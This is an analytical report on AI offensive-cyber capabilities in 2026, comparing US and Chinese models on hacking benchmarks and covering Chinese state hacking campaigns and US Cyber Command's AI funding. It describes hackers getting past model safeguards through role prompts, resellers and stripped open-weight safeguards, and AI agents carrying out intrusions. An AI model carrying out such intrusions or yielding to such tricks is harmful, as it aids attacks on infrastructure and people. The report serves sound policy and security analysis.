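There is less evidence of a jump in finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one new low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that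 Mythos Preview mainly saves people time by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not tell from its tests whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A later version was the first model to clear both of AISI's simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

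### The Chinese models catch up with April

In September 2025, American models were clearly ahead of Chinese models on almost any hacking test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 74 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, while DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40 percent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

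Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and headlines soon said it had matched Mythos at finding bugs. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the claim rested partly on a test by the security company Semgrep of a single type of flaw, in which websites let users open records that belong to someone else. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 percent, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 32 to 37 percent. The result was respectable against a product anyone could buy, but the test did not include Mythos. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) included Mythos Preview, which scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

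A month later UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws exploited to run any code (of 41) | Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 | 17 |
| Leading US models | 76% | 20 | 28.5 |

The largest difference is in the second column of numbers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that neither Chinese model reached the top of the exploitation ladder. Kimi K3 did, however, complete the whole simulated intrusion in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is three points higher here than in CAISI's report of the same month, so scores should be compared only within one test.

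GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its lead over Mythos 5 is about ten flaws out of 1,507, on a test where the top models have little room left to improve. On ExploitBench, where they have plenty of room to improve, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

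Z.ai still improved its model very quickly, more than doubling its exploitation scores in about two months without building a new base model. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company attributes every gain to post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a huge body of text. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But the company had deliberately given the model hacking tasks to practise on, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so its developers almost certainly expected some improvement.

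Anthropic then published its own comparison in September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance. Anthropic sells a competing product and had an interest in showing that its April warnings were right, but Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is close to the one CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. In August, then, a freely downloadable Chinese model was roughly as good at building browser exploits as the best American model had been in April, though Anthropic had a better model by August.

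GLM-5.3 did worse in long operations. It completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. No open-weight model had finished any of Irregular's scenarios until Kimi K3 did in August, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

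Irregular also found a problem with tests of how well models find flaws. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code reconstructed from memory, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. A model that has memorized the original code of a well-known program can spot what someone has changed in it. This doesn't work on software that wasn't in its training data, so scores on public code may exaggerate how well a model finds flaws elsewhere. American models are trained on much of the same public code, so the problem may well affect their scores too.

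One test avoided this problem by using web applications built for it. In November the Israeli company A Security ran seven models, one at a time, in its own system of four cooperating agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the planted flaws per run, ahead of GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 86 percent, while the OpenAI and xAI models did no better, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Each application had only 14 flaws, so DeepSeek led by one flaw, and the test included no Anthropic model. Costs differed far more, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw for DeepSeek's model and $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though these figures leave out several other parts of the system.

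### Turning scores into months

To express a gap in months, testers usually look for the older American model that a Chinese model matches and count the time between the two releases. CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, with a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

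CAISI scales its ability scores so that every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Across five subjects, including hacking, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times better odds on any task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99 percent of the time, V4 Pro should solve it 88 percent of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves a harder task half the time, V4 Pro should solve it only 7 percent of the time. Easy tests therefore make the two countries' models look close. CAISI put the gap at eight months because V4 Pro's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

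Other testers got quite different results for the same model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* placed it five months behind on a set of 70 short hacking tasks. In The Last Ones, it did worse than an American model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best of its time.

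The main estimates from 2026 are these:

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and US models, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
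| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 and US models, hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models, general ability | About 3 months |

The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, used scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. President Trump has said the American lead is "at least a year", which is longer than any estimate in the table.

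A good part of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of benchmark. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, but not to private tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks of various abilities and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. The gap is also wider on long tasks. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven in simulated networks, although it considers the second figure weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. Estimates based mostly on exploit-building will therefore differ from those that include many long intrusions, which may be why CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about GLM-5.3.

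Most of these estimates use open-weight models to represent China and closed models to represent America. This works only while the best open-weight models are Chinese and Chinese laboratories release the weights of their best models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for safety testing, so the best Chinese model during that time was not open-weight. Unreleased models are a larger unknown. Trump could be right if American laboratories have far better models in-house, but the tests also leave out any models that Chinese laboratories have not released.

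The gap also depends on when it is measured, because it widens whenever an American laboratory releases a stronger model and narrows at the next Chinese release. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its later figure of four to seven months suggests that China is catching up. But the later figure comes from comparing GLM-5.2 with American models released before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that it does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

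If progress speeds up, one model's lead over another can get shorter in time while the gap in ability widens. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. A model seven months ahead is 1.8 times as capable as its follower at the slower pace and 2.8 times as capable at the faster one. Even a model five months ahead is 2.1 times as capable at the faster pace.

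### Whether the gap is the right thing to measure

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that absolute ability matters more than the gap between American and Chinese models. A hospital with an unpatched server is at risk once criminals can get a model good enough to break in, even if an American model could do it faster. Criminals can already get such models for some targets. AISI and CAISI judged in July that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once it had initial access. In October, Epoch AI researchers had GLM-5.3 study Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

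Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reached a similar conclusion in June, when GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model. He agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its closest allies that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking AI out of the wrong hands. For exploit-building, this claim was premature, since GLM-5.2 could not complete a single exploit in the joint test, but it would have been accurate two months later.

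The counterargument is that a lead gives defenders time to repair flaws. AISI calls the gap a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic reports, for example, that the organisations to which it gave Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before a comparable open-weight model existed. GLM-5.3's users can't exploit the flaws that those organisations also repaired, as long as the target machine has been updated.

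Each argument is right about different targets. A few months' lead is valuable for software such as browsers and phone operating systems, whose makers can find and fix a flaw and send the fix to most users within weeks. CNAS has the better argument about organisations that are slow to install fixes. Even for browsers, the Firefox result somewhat weakens the case for the lead, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

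### From a model's score to a state's hackers

CAISI and AISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Most hackers don't have that access, and the same models may refuse when a member of the public asks for an exploit. GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's exploit-building trials, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove whatever safeguards it has. For a hacker without special access, the gap in practice is therefore smaller than the tests show, and a Chinese model may be the better tool for some tasks.

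State hackers have more models to choose from. An American agency may be able to obtain a model without the public safeguards. Chinese hackers can run GLM-5.3 on their own machines or misuse an American model under a false identity, as the group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 did. They therefore have access to at least the best Chinese model, and may also have access to more capable ones.

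They also bring skills and tools that no benchmark includes. In one of Anthropic's experiments with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, a researcher supplied public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. GLM-5.3-Flash combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. A test of a model working alone would miss most of the value of those 20 minutes, and an intelligence service can afford to employ many such people.

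A weaker model can partly make up for its lack of ability if it is cheap enough to run many times. AISI put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated network at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts at The Last Ones. At that rate, 22 independent attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. This approach can work for criminals who attack thousands of companies, but not for a spy targeting one particular ministry, because every failed attempt may alert the people guarding it.

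Model scores are therefore a fairly good guide to how many weakly defended organisations an attacker can hit. They are a much weaker guide to whether China or the United States could break into a well-defended network and stay there undetected, partly because attackers may have gained that access long before these models existed.

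## How China organises its hacking and how it sees the contest

The Chinese state buys much of its hacking from private companies. It most likely broke into American utilities because of a possible war over Taiwan rather than a contest over AI.

### Agencies, contractors and recruits

The Ministry of State Security has a department in every province, and several of these run their own foreign hacking operations. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) hacks mainly for military purposes. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, pays for intrusions against targets including dissidents and exiles.

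In February 2024 somebody posted more than 500 internal files from the Shanghai contractor i-Soon on GitHub, including chat logs, contracts and sales brochures. One spreadsheet listed 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records. American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers in March 2025, and said that the company asked between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes an agency ordered the intrusion. At other times i-Soon stole the data first and then offered it to offices of the two ministries, at least 43 in all. An intrusion by such a company is therefore weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing want, because the company may have picked the victim itself in the hope of a sale.

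Other contractors supply equipment and help hide attacks. The FBI gave the name QTFY to a group employed by Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA. Lee's *Dark models* (2026) reports that the group operated from May 2018 until June 2026, when it scanned an American election system and failed to get in. One of its products, QScan, searched the internet for vulnerable machines. According to Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster*, another product, QTRouter, came connected to a relay network that hid the source of attacks, so customers didn't have to build their own. The Justice Department seized the internet domains behind both products in August 2026. Court papers named NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate among the targets, though Blaze Media's *China’s hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026) cautions that the public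 evidence does not show a breach at every organisation on the list. A larger contractor, Integrity Technology Group, ran a network of more than 200,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices in 2024, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

The hackers also divide up the work of an intrusion. Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, tracks a group called Sylvanite that breaks in through remote-access devices, often within 48 hours of a flaw becoming public. Sylvanite then hands the access to a second group, which goes deeper into the network. Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI told Infosecurity Magazine that China's advantage comes less from AI than from the scale and coordination of its espionage.

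Universities supply many of the recruits. In a 2021 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that state security officers in Hainan province worked with university staff to find hackers and linguists. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds research institutes and part-time cyber militias as sources, and puts the whole pipeline at hundreds of thousands of people. Most of them presumably do ordinary security work.

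Hacking contests give students practice and produce exploits. In 2018 the authorities stopped Chinese researchers from entering foreign contests, where they had won many prizes. A domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, began in Chengdu that November. The winner of its $200,000 top prize showed how to take over an iPhone, and Apple fixed the flaws two months after the contest. *MIT Technology Review* later reported that, before the fix, hackers had used the same method against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government watches closely. A 2021 rule also gives the government early notice of software flaws.

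### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the American government disclosed that a Chinese group, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, had broken into infrastructure in the United States and in Guam, the Pacific island whose bases American forces would rely on in a war over Taiwan. In February 2024 the FBI, the NSA and CISA published a much fuller account, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years, so they got in by early 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

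The hackers usually entered through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device, then stole an administrator's password and logged in as that administrator. They used the administrative tools already on the victim's machines, a practice known as living off the land, which left little malicious software to detect. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. They also returned to copy the password database so that they would still have access after passwords changed. In one network they probably copied it from three servers over four years.

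American agencies have high confidence that the purpose was pre-positioning, partly because the hackers took passwords and studied the network but showed little interest in other data. They also tried the manufacturers' default passwords on industrial equipment, and in one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second. They spent about 300 days in the network of the electricity and water department in Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts. The department seems unlikely to have held secrets that would interest an intelligence service.

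Dragos found the same pattern in 2025 at American electricity, oil and gas companies. SoylentNews quoted its chief executive, Robert Lee, as saying that a group Dragos calls Voltzite had got "inside the control loop" that runs the industrial processes. Dragos considers Voltzite closely correlated with Volt Typhoon. Lee said that what the hackers took had no use as intellectual property and was useful only for disruption. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, but the agencies reached the same conclusion after examining different victims.

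In December 2023 the FBI broke up the network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon was using, but the group was already building a replacement. Researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen described this replacement, which they call Silent Train, in October 2026. For each session the hackers connect up to six hijacked devices and rented servers in a new chain, then take it apart afterwards. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that the hackers could rebuild a chain in under two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average. Ordinary scripts can work at that speed, so the speed isn't a sign of AI.

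The group used Silent Train to exploit at least four zero-days in products that companies use to manage whole networks from one place. An intruder who controls such a product doesn't need to move from machine to machine. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026), this gave the group its usual results with much less effort and left few traces. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims.

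Most of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, and the hackers used the network both to break in and to copy data out. These are ordinary targets for spies, but Lumen believes the concentration on Hawaii, California and Texas reflects preparation to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. Its researchers also warn that they have not seen everything the group does. Volt Typhoon probably both spies and prepares for sabotage, and the evidence for sabotage is strongest at the utilities. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes Michael Horka, who led the research, as saying that the hackers "were purposely trying to stay extremely quiet", which is what today's AI hacking agents do worst.

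China denies all of this. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports claiming that American intelligence agencies had invented Volt Typhoon to win money from Congress, and that a criminal ransomware group was behind the activity. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, speaking privately at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as an indirect admission. The remarks were ambiguous, and the account comes from the American side. If it is accurate, the motive was deterrence over Taiwan, which Beijing would have had even without large language models.

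### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a much more conventional spying operation, but an unusually large one. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), issued jointly by agencies from 13 countries, dates it to at least 2021. The hackers took over the large routers that carry traffic for telephone and internet companies, changed their settings to keep access, and in some cases had the routers send them copies of the traffic. They also broke into hotel and transport networks. Data from all these networks could let Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements around the world.

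The agencies link the campaign to three Chinese companies that serve units of the PLA and the Ministry of State Security. By August 2025, the agencies had not seen the hackers use any zero-days. The hackers were having "considerable success" with flaws that were already public, one of which dated from 2018, so they didn't need an advanced AI model to find them.

American victims included AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The hackers recorded calls of "very senior" political figures, according to a Biden administration official quoted in ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. CSIS says the hackers' targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates, and that they also compromised systems that law enforcement uses for wiretaps. That access could reveal which Chinese agents the FBI was listening to. The hackers also spent almost a year inside National Guard networks.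 In December 2025 investigators found that intruders, reportedly from the same group, had compromised email accounts of congressional staff, including staff of the House committee on China, though it was unclear whether they had read the messages.

Officials still can't say with confidence that the Salt Typhoon hackers are gone. In March 2026 the FBI was investigating suspicious activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and surveillance warrants. *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) found no clear connection to Salt Typhoon. It also reported that the FBI's director had pushed out some of the experts handling the response to that campaign, so Washington caused at least part of its own difficulty.

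Beijing has denied responsibility for Salt Typhoon too.

### AI in Chinese operations

The first documented uses of AI were modest. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that two Chinese state groups had used OpenAI's models to translate documents, research targets and correct code. AI did far more in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude carried out most of the tactical work. The targets were technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The hackers ran several copies of Claude at once, but Claude mostly used free, publicly available security-testing tools. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access on to other teams after collecting what it wanted, which fits how Chinese hackers generally divide their work.

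Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could look for. He expected existing defences to catch the free tools anyway. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much useful work out of a model that often refused or frustrated everyone else. Anthropic also corrected the speed given in its first announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

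Other observers have now seen agents do comparable work in later tests and cases, so there is much less reason to share Tentler's doubt. Beaumont's complaint still stands, and it applies equally to Anthropic's judgement that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

Reports of hackers using AI models multiplied in 2026. Google described Chinese hackers who told a model to act as a senior security auditor so that it would look for flaws in particular devices, and who gave models collections of past flaws to improve the models' guesses. TrendAI found a group running Claude inside a victim's network, where it stole passwords, moved between machines and generated decoy files. The group reached Claude through resellers that hid the group's identity. TrendAI suspected, with low confidence, that the group was Earth Lamia, a known Chinese group.

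The most autonomous case was in Taiwan. Over four days in early July, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. When one approach failed, another agent looked for a different one. The Israeli company Dream, which found the operation, called it the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents without saying who was responsible, and Dream could not tell which model the agents ran on.

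These agents were fast but probably not stealthy. Google reported in September that another Chinese group had partly solved this problem by running AI tools on the victim's own machines. The hackers then use the victim's computing power and passwords and send less traffic across the network's boundary, where defenders are most likely to notice it. If the technique spreads, agents will become more useful for long-term spying, and perhaps for pre-positioning.

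Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that the choice of model also affects whether hacking is detected. Anthropic could uncover the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using a model on its servers. Chinese model developers do not report criminal use of their products, and a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no record with any company. Lee cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open-source models to survey targets and write malware.

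This argument is partly right, because without Anthropic's records nobody would have known how Claude and its operators divided the work. But investigators had identified Chinese hackers for two decades before any AI company could help them. They found Silent Train in network traffic, and they traced QTFY to a company in Nanjing. An agent still has to send its commands from somewhere and bring the stolen data back. Locally run models will probably make it harder to learn how much of an attack AI carried out, and somewhat harder to stop one early, but they probably won't make the culprit untraceable.

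The public record may also overstate the role of American models, because American companies can monitor their own models and publish what they see. Colin Ferris of the security company Silverfort warned in Infosecurity Magazine against basing assumptions about what the Chinese state can do with AI on a single operation.

### Is China a peer?

In the CSIS commentary, Nikita Shah goes further than most by calling China a peer competitor of the United States in cyberspace, and the stronger of the two in some areas of offensive hacking. Shah bases this on China's sophistication, scale, stealth and strategy, and notes that Dutch military intelligence recently put the two countries "on an even footing" in offensive capability.

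Her evidence for scale and stealth is good. China has many hackers and contractors, and when the FBI disrupted one of Volt Typhoon's relay networks, the group had another. Her evidence on AI is thin. She thinks Salt Typhoon's ability to pick out individuals from a mass of stolen data suggests the use of language models, but anyone with call records can search them for a telephone number. She also mentions suggestions that China built its own, more autonomous version of Mythos Preview a few years ago. The Beijing company 360 Security Technology has claimed to have a comparable system, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. If Chinese intelligence had had such a model for years, it is odd that a group working for the state was tricking Claude into helping it in September 2025. The agency with the model may not have shared it, since the system is so fragmented.

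Counts of known operations also favour China, because Western governments and security companies publicise Chinese intrusions by the dozen, while most successful American intrusions in China stay secret. China has been inside American telephone networks for years, so it is reasonable to call it a "peer", but nobody outside the two governments has the evidence to say that it is ahead.

Shah warns against treating China as invincible, and she partly blames the problem on the Trump administration's cuts to American cyber agencies since 2025. She still proposes restoring American superiority. Repairing the routers and rehiring the investigators would be worthwhile even if the United States could not regain superiority.

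### How China describes American hacking and American AI

Chinese officials present their country as the victim of American hacking. Some independent evidence supports them. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described how the NSA broke into the servers of Huawei, China's largest telecommunications equipment maker. More recent accusations rest on the Chinese government's own claims. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA operatives and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of using 42 hacking tools over more than two years to break into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. The American government did not confirm either operation. Both are plausible because they fit the NSA's mission, but that doesn't prove the details.

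On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, extended the complaint to AI in an article for an official magazine. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that the article named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as a risk to Chinese infrastructure. Chen wrote that AI makes it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, and that some countries and organisations can now use it to carry out complex attacks. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026), the state newspaper's account for foreign readers, reports the warning but omits the models' names.

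Chen's alarm is partly self-serving, since his own ministry hacks foreign networks and he was asking for stronger security reviews and a new platform to monitor AI risks. American officials have likewise cited Chinese hackers to support their own proposals. But Chen may also be sincere. Chinese networks run much of the software that Anthropic's chosen organisations were checking with Mythos Preview. To Beijing, a programme that lets a rival's companies find flaws in that software first looks much as Volt Typhoon's stolen passwords look to Washington.

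The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* puts "hostile forces" that spread rumours and fake videos first among the spy chief's concerns, ahead of hacking. He also worried about Chinese users who paste sensitive information into foreign chatbots, and about countries that use national security as a reason to withhold technology. He described AI as "the main arena of global technological competition" (translated by David Cowhig, 2026) and as a new arena of rivalry between major powers. Parts of this would fit easily into an American speech, but he did not describe a finishing line after which one country is safe and the other is at its mercy.

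Donald Trump supplied one the same day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to The New Indian Express.

Chen did not respond to the American companies then calling for slower development. The day before, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed that AI companies, the United States and other democracies coordinate, a group that excludes China. Chinese leaders still call for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, along with control of the risks. They rejected the American charge of improper distillation, saying the practice is common in the industry and accusing Washington of seeking a monopoly.

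### One race or several

China's main AI policy is about using the technology. The State Council's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Hacking is not among them, though a public plan would be unlikely to include it. The initiative set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

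Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), instead describes several races, in which China tries to make models cheaper to run, spread them widely and build AI into physical products such as robots and cars. Spending supports his view. If the Chinese government believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the rest, it would surely have found more money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

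Chan does not present this as entirely a free choice, because American export controls left Chinese laboratories short of advanced chips but still able to compete on efficiency. He notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching general intelligence, but the programme he compares to the Manhattan Project is China's effort to make its own chips, which American controls helped to accelerate. If that effort succeeds, Beijing could join the race that Washington believes is already under way, and Chan's account would need revising.

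The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* is more hopeful than Shah. It argues that Chinese leaders are open to the idea that sharing what they have learned may serve China's interests. Shah sees a country mobilising its whole society to dominate cyberspace, and cites the goal of becoming a "cyber superpower" in its latest five-year plan. That ambition is real, but it predates the competition over language models. Xi Jinping has used the phrase since 2014, when it covered broadband and domestic software as well as security, and many translators prefer the milder "strong cyber power".

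Chan and Shah can both be right, because he describes China's AI policy and she describes its conduct in other countries' networks. Open-weight models connect the two. Chinese companies release them to win users, and the government likes them because they spread Chinese technology abroad. Each release also gives a better free tool to contractors who charge per hacked inbox, whether or not anyone in Beijing intended it.

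## American money and programmes for AI hacking agents

Congress has funded military hacking for decades, but it first gave Cyber Command dedicated money for AI in July 2025. Since then, the command has received or requested several hundred million dollars for AI. This is a small part of the Pentagon's cyber budget and a tiny fraction of what American companies spend on AI.

### The budget law of July 2025

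The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025, gave the Pentagon money on top of its annual budget. It set aside $1 billion over four years for "offensive cyber operations" without defining them, according to TechRadar's *Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" set to award $1 billion funding*. The money is meant to strengthen Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would run a war against China. The House Armed Services Committee's *OBBB HASC and SASC Defense Legislation Summary* lists the $12 billion for the region under the heading "Pacific Deterrence". TechRadar's inference that the hackers' main target would be China is reasonable, though the command also plans for a war with North Korea.

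A different section of the law provides $250 million "for the expansion of Cyber Command artificial intelligence lines of effort". The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005* (2025), contains no further explanation. The item is one line in a long list that includes cruise missiles and high-altitude balloons. The Pentagon has until September 2029 to commit the money.

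In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025), the Department of Defense requested $500 million for Cyber Command's AI, twice what Congress provided. It also requested $1 billion for "classified cyber", which officials described only as a priority. It is unclear whether this is the same $1 billion that Congress set aside for offensive operations.

### The request for 2027

The administration asked for nearly $20.5 billion for all the Pentagon's cyber activities in fiscal year 2027, up from about $15.1 billion the year before, MeriTalk reports. About $12.1 billion is mainly for protecting the Pentagon's own networks and weapons. Another $7.7 billion is for cyberspace operations, which include attacks and some defensive missions, and $633 million is for research.

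The previous year's request for operations was $5.4 billion, including about $2.6 billion for Cyber Command, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request*. The new request would raise spending on operations by 43 percent and Cyber Command's share to $4.1 billion. Operations would make up 38 percent of the cyber total, up only slightly from 36 percent, because the Pentagon also asked for much more money for protection.

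Some members of Congress wanted more than the request for Cyber Command. At a House hearing, Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, asked whether the request matched the urgency of the threat. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, replied that she expected more from better-trained operators than from a larger force.

The AI money is a separate line within Cyber Command's research budget. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reports that it would grow from $5 million to $138 million. The headline percentage is correct but leaves out the $250 million from the July 2025 law, so the real increase is much smaller. The $138 million is only about 3 percent of Cyber Command's request, and the command expects to need less each year afterwards, falling to $47 million in 2030. This looks more like setup costs than the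 start of an arms race, although budget forecasts for three years ahead are often wrong.

Cyber Command listed four uses for the money. AI would sort through large amounts of intelligence and track adversaries' activities. It would also help choose targets and plan offensive missions, so that the same number of operators could carry out more of them. Defenders would use it to analyse malicious software faster, including software that American teams find on allies' networks. The rest of the money would pay for testing, training and access to language models at several levels of classification, and for connecting AI agents to the command's systems. Most of this would help analysts and planners. The public description does not include an agent that breaks into a foreign network by itself, but Cyber Command would presumably keep such a project classified.

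### The AI Acceleration Strategy

Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January 2026. The Cipher Brief (2026) summarises its message as "speed wins", meaning that moving too slowly is now more dangerous than moving imperfectly. One of the strategy's seven flagship projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for running battles and advising commanders, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

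Hegseth's comparison of the two risks is easier to justify for defence than for attacks on foreign networks. The FBI has found that some users of ARTEX can take over privileged accounts in less than three hours, and an agency facing such attackers needs defences that work at a similar speed. In an operation against a foreign network, the attacker usually chooses when to start, so a week of extra testing may do no harm.

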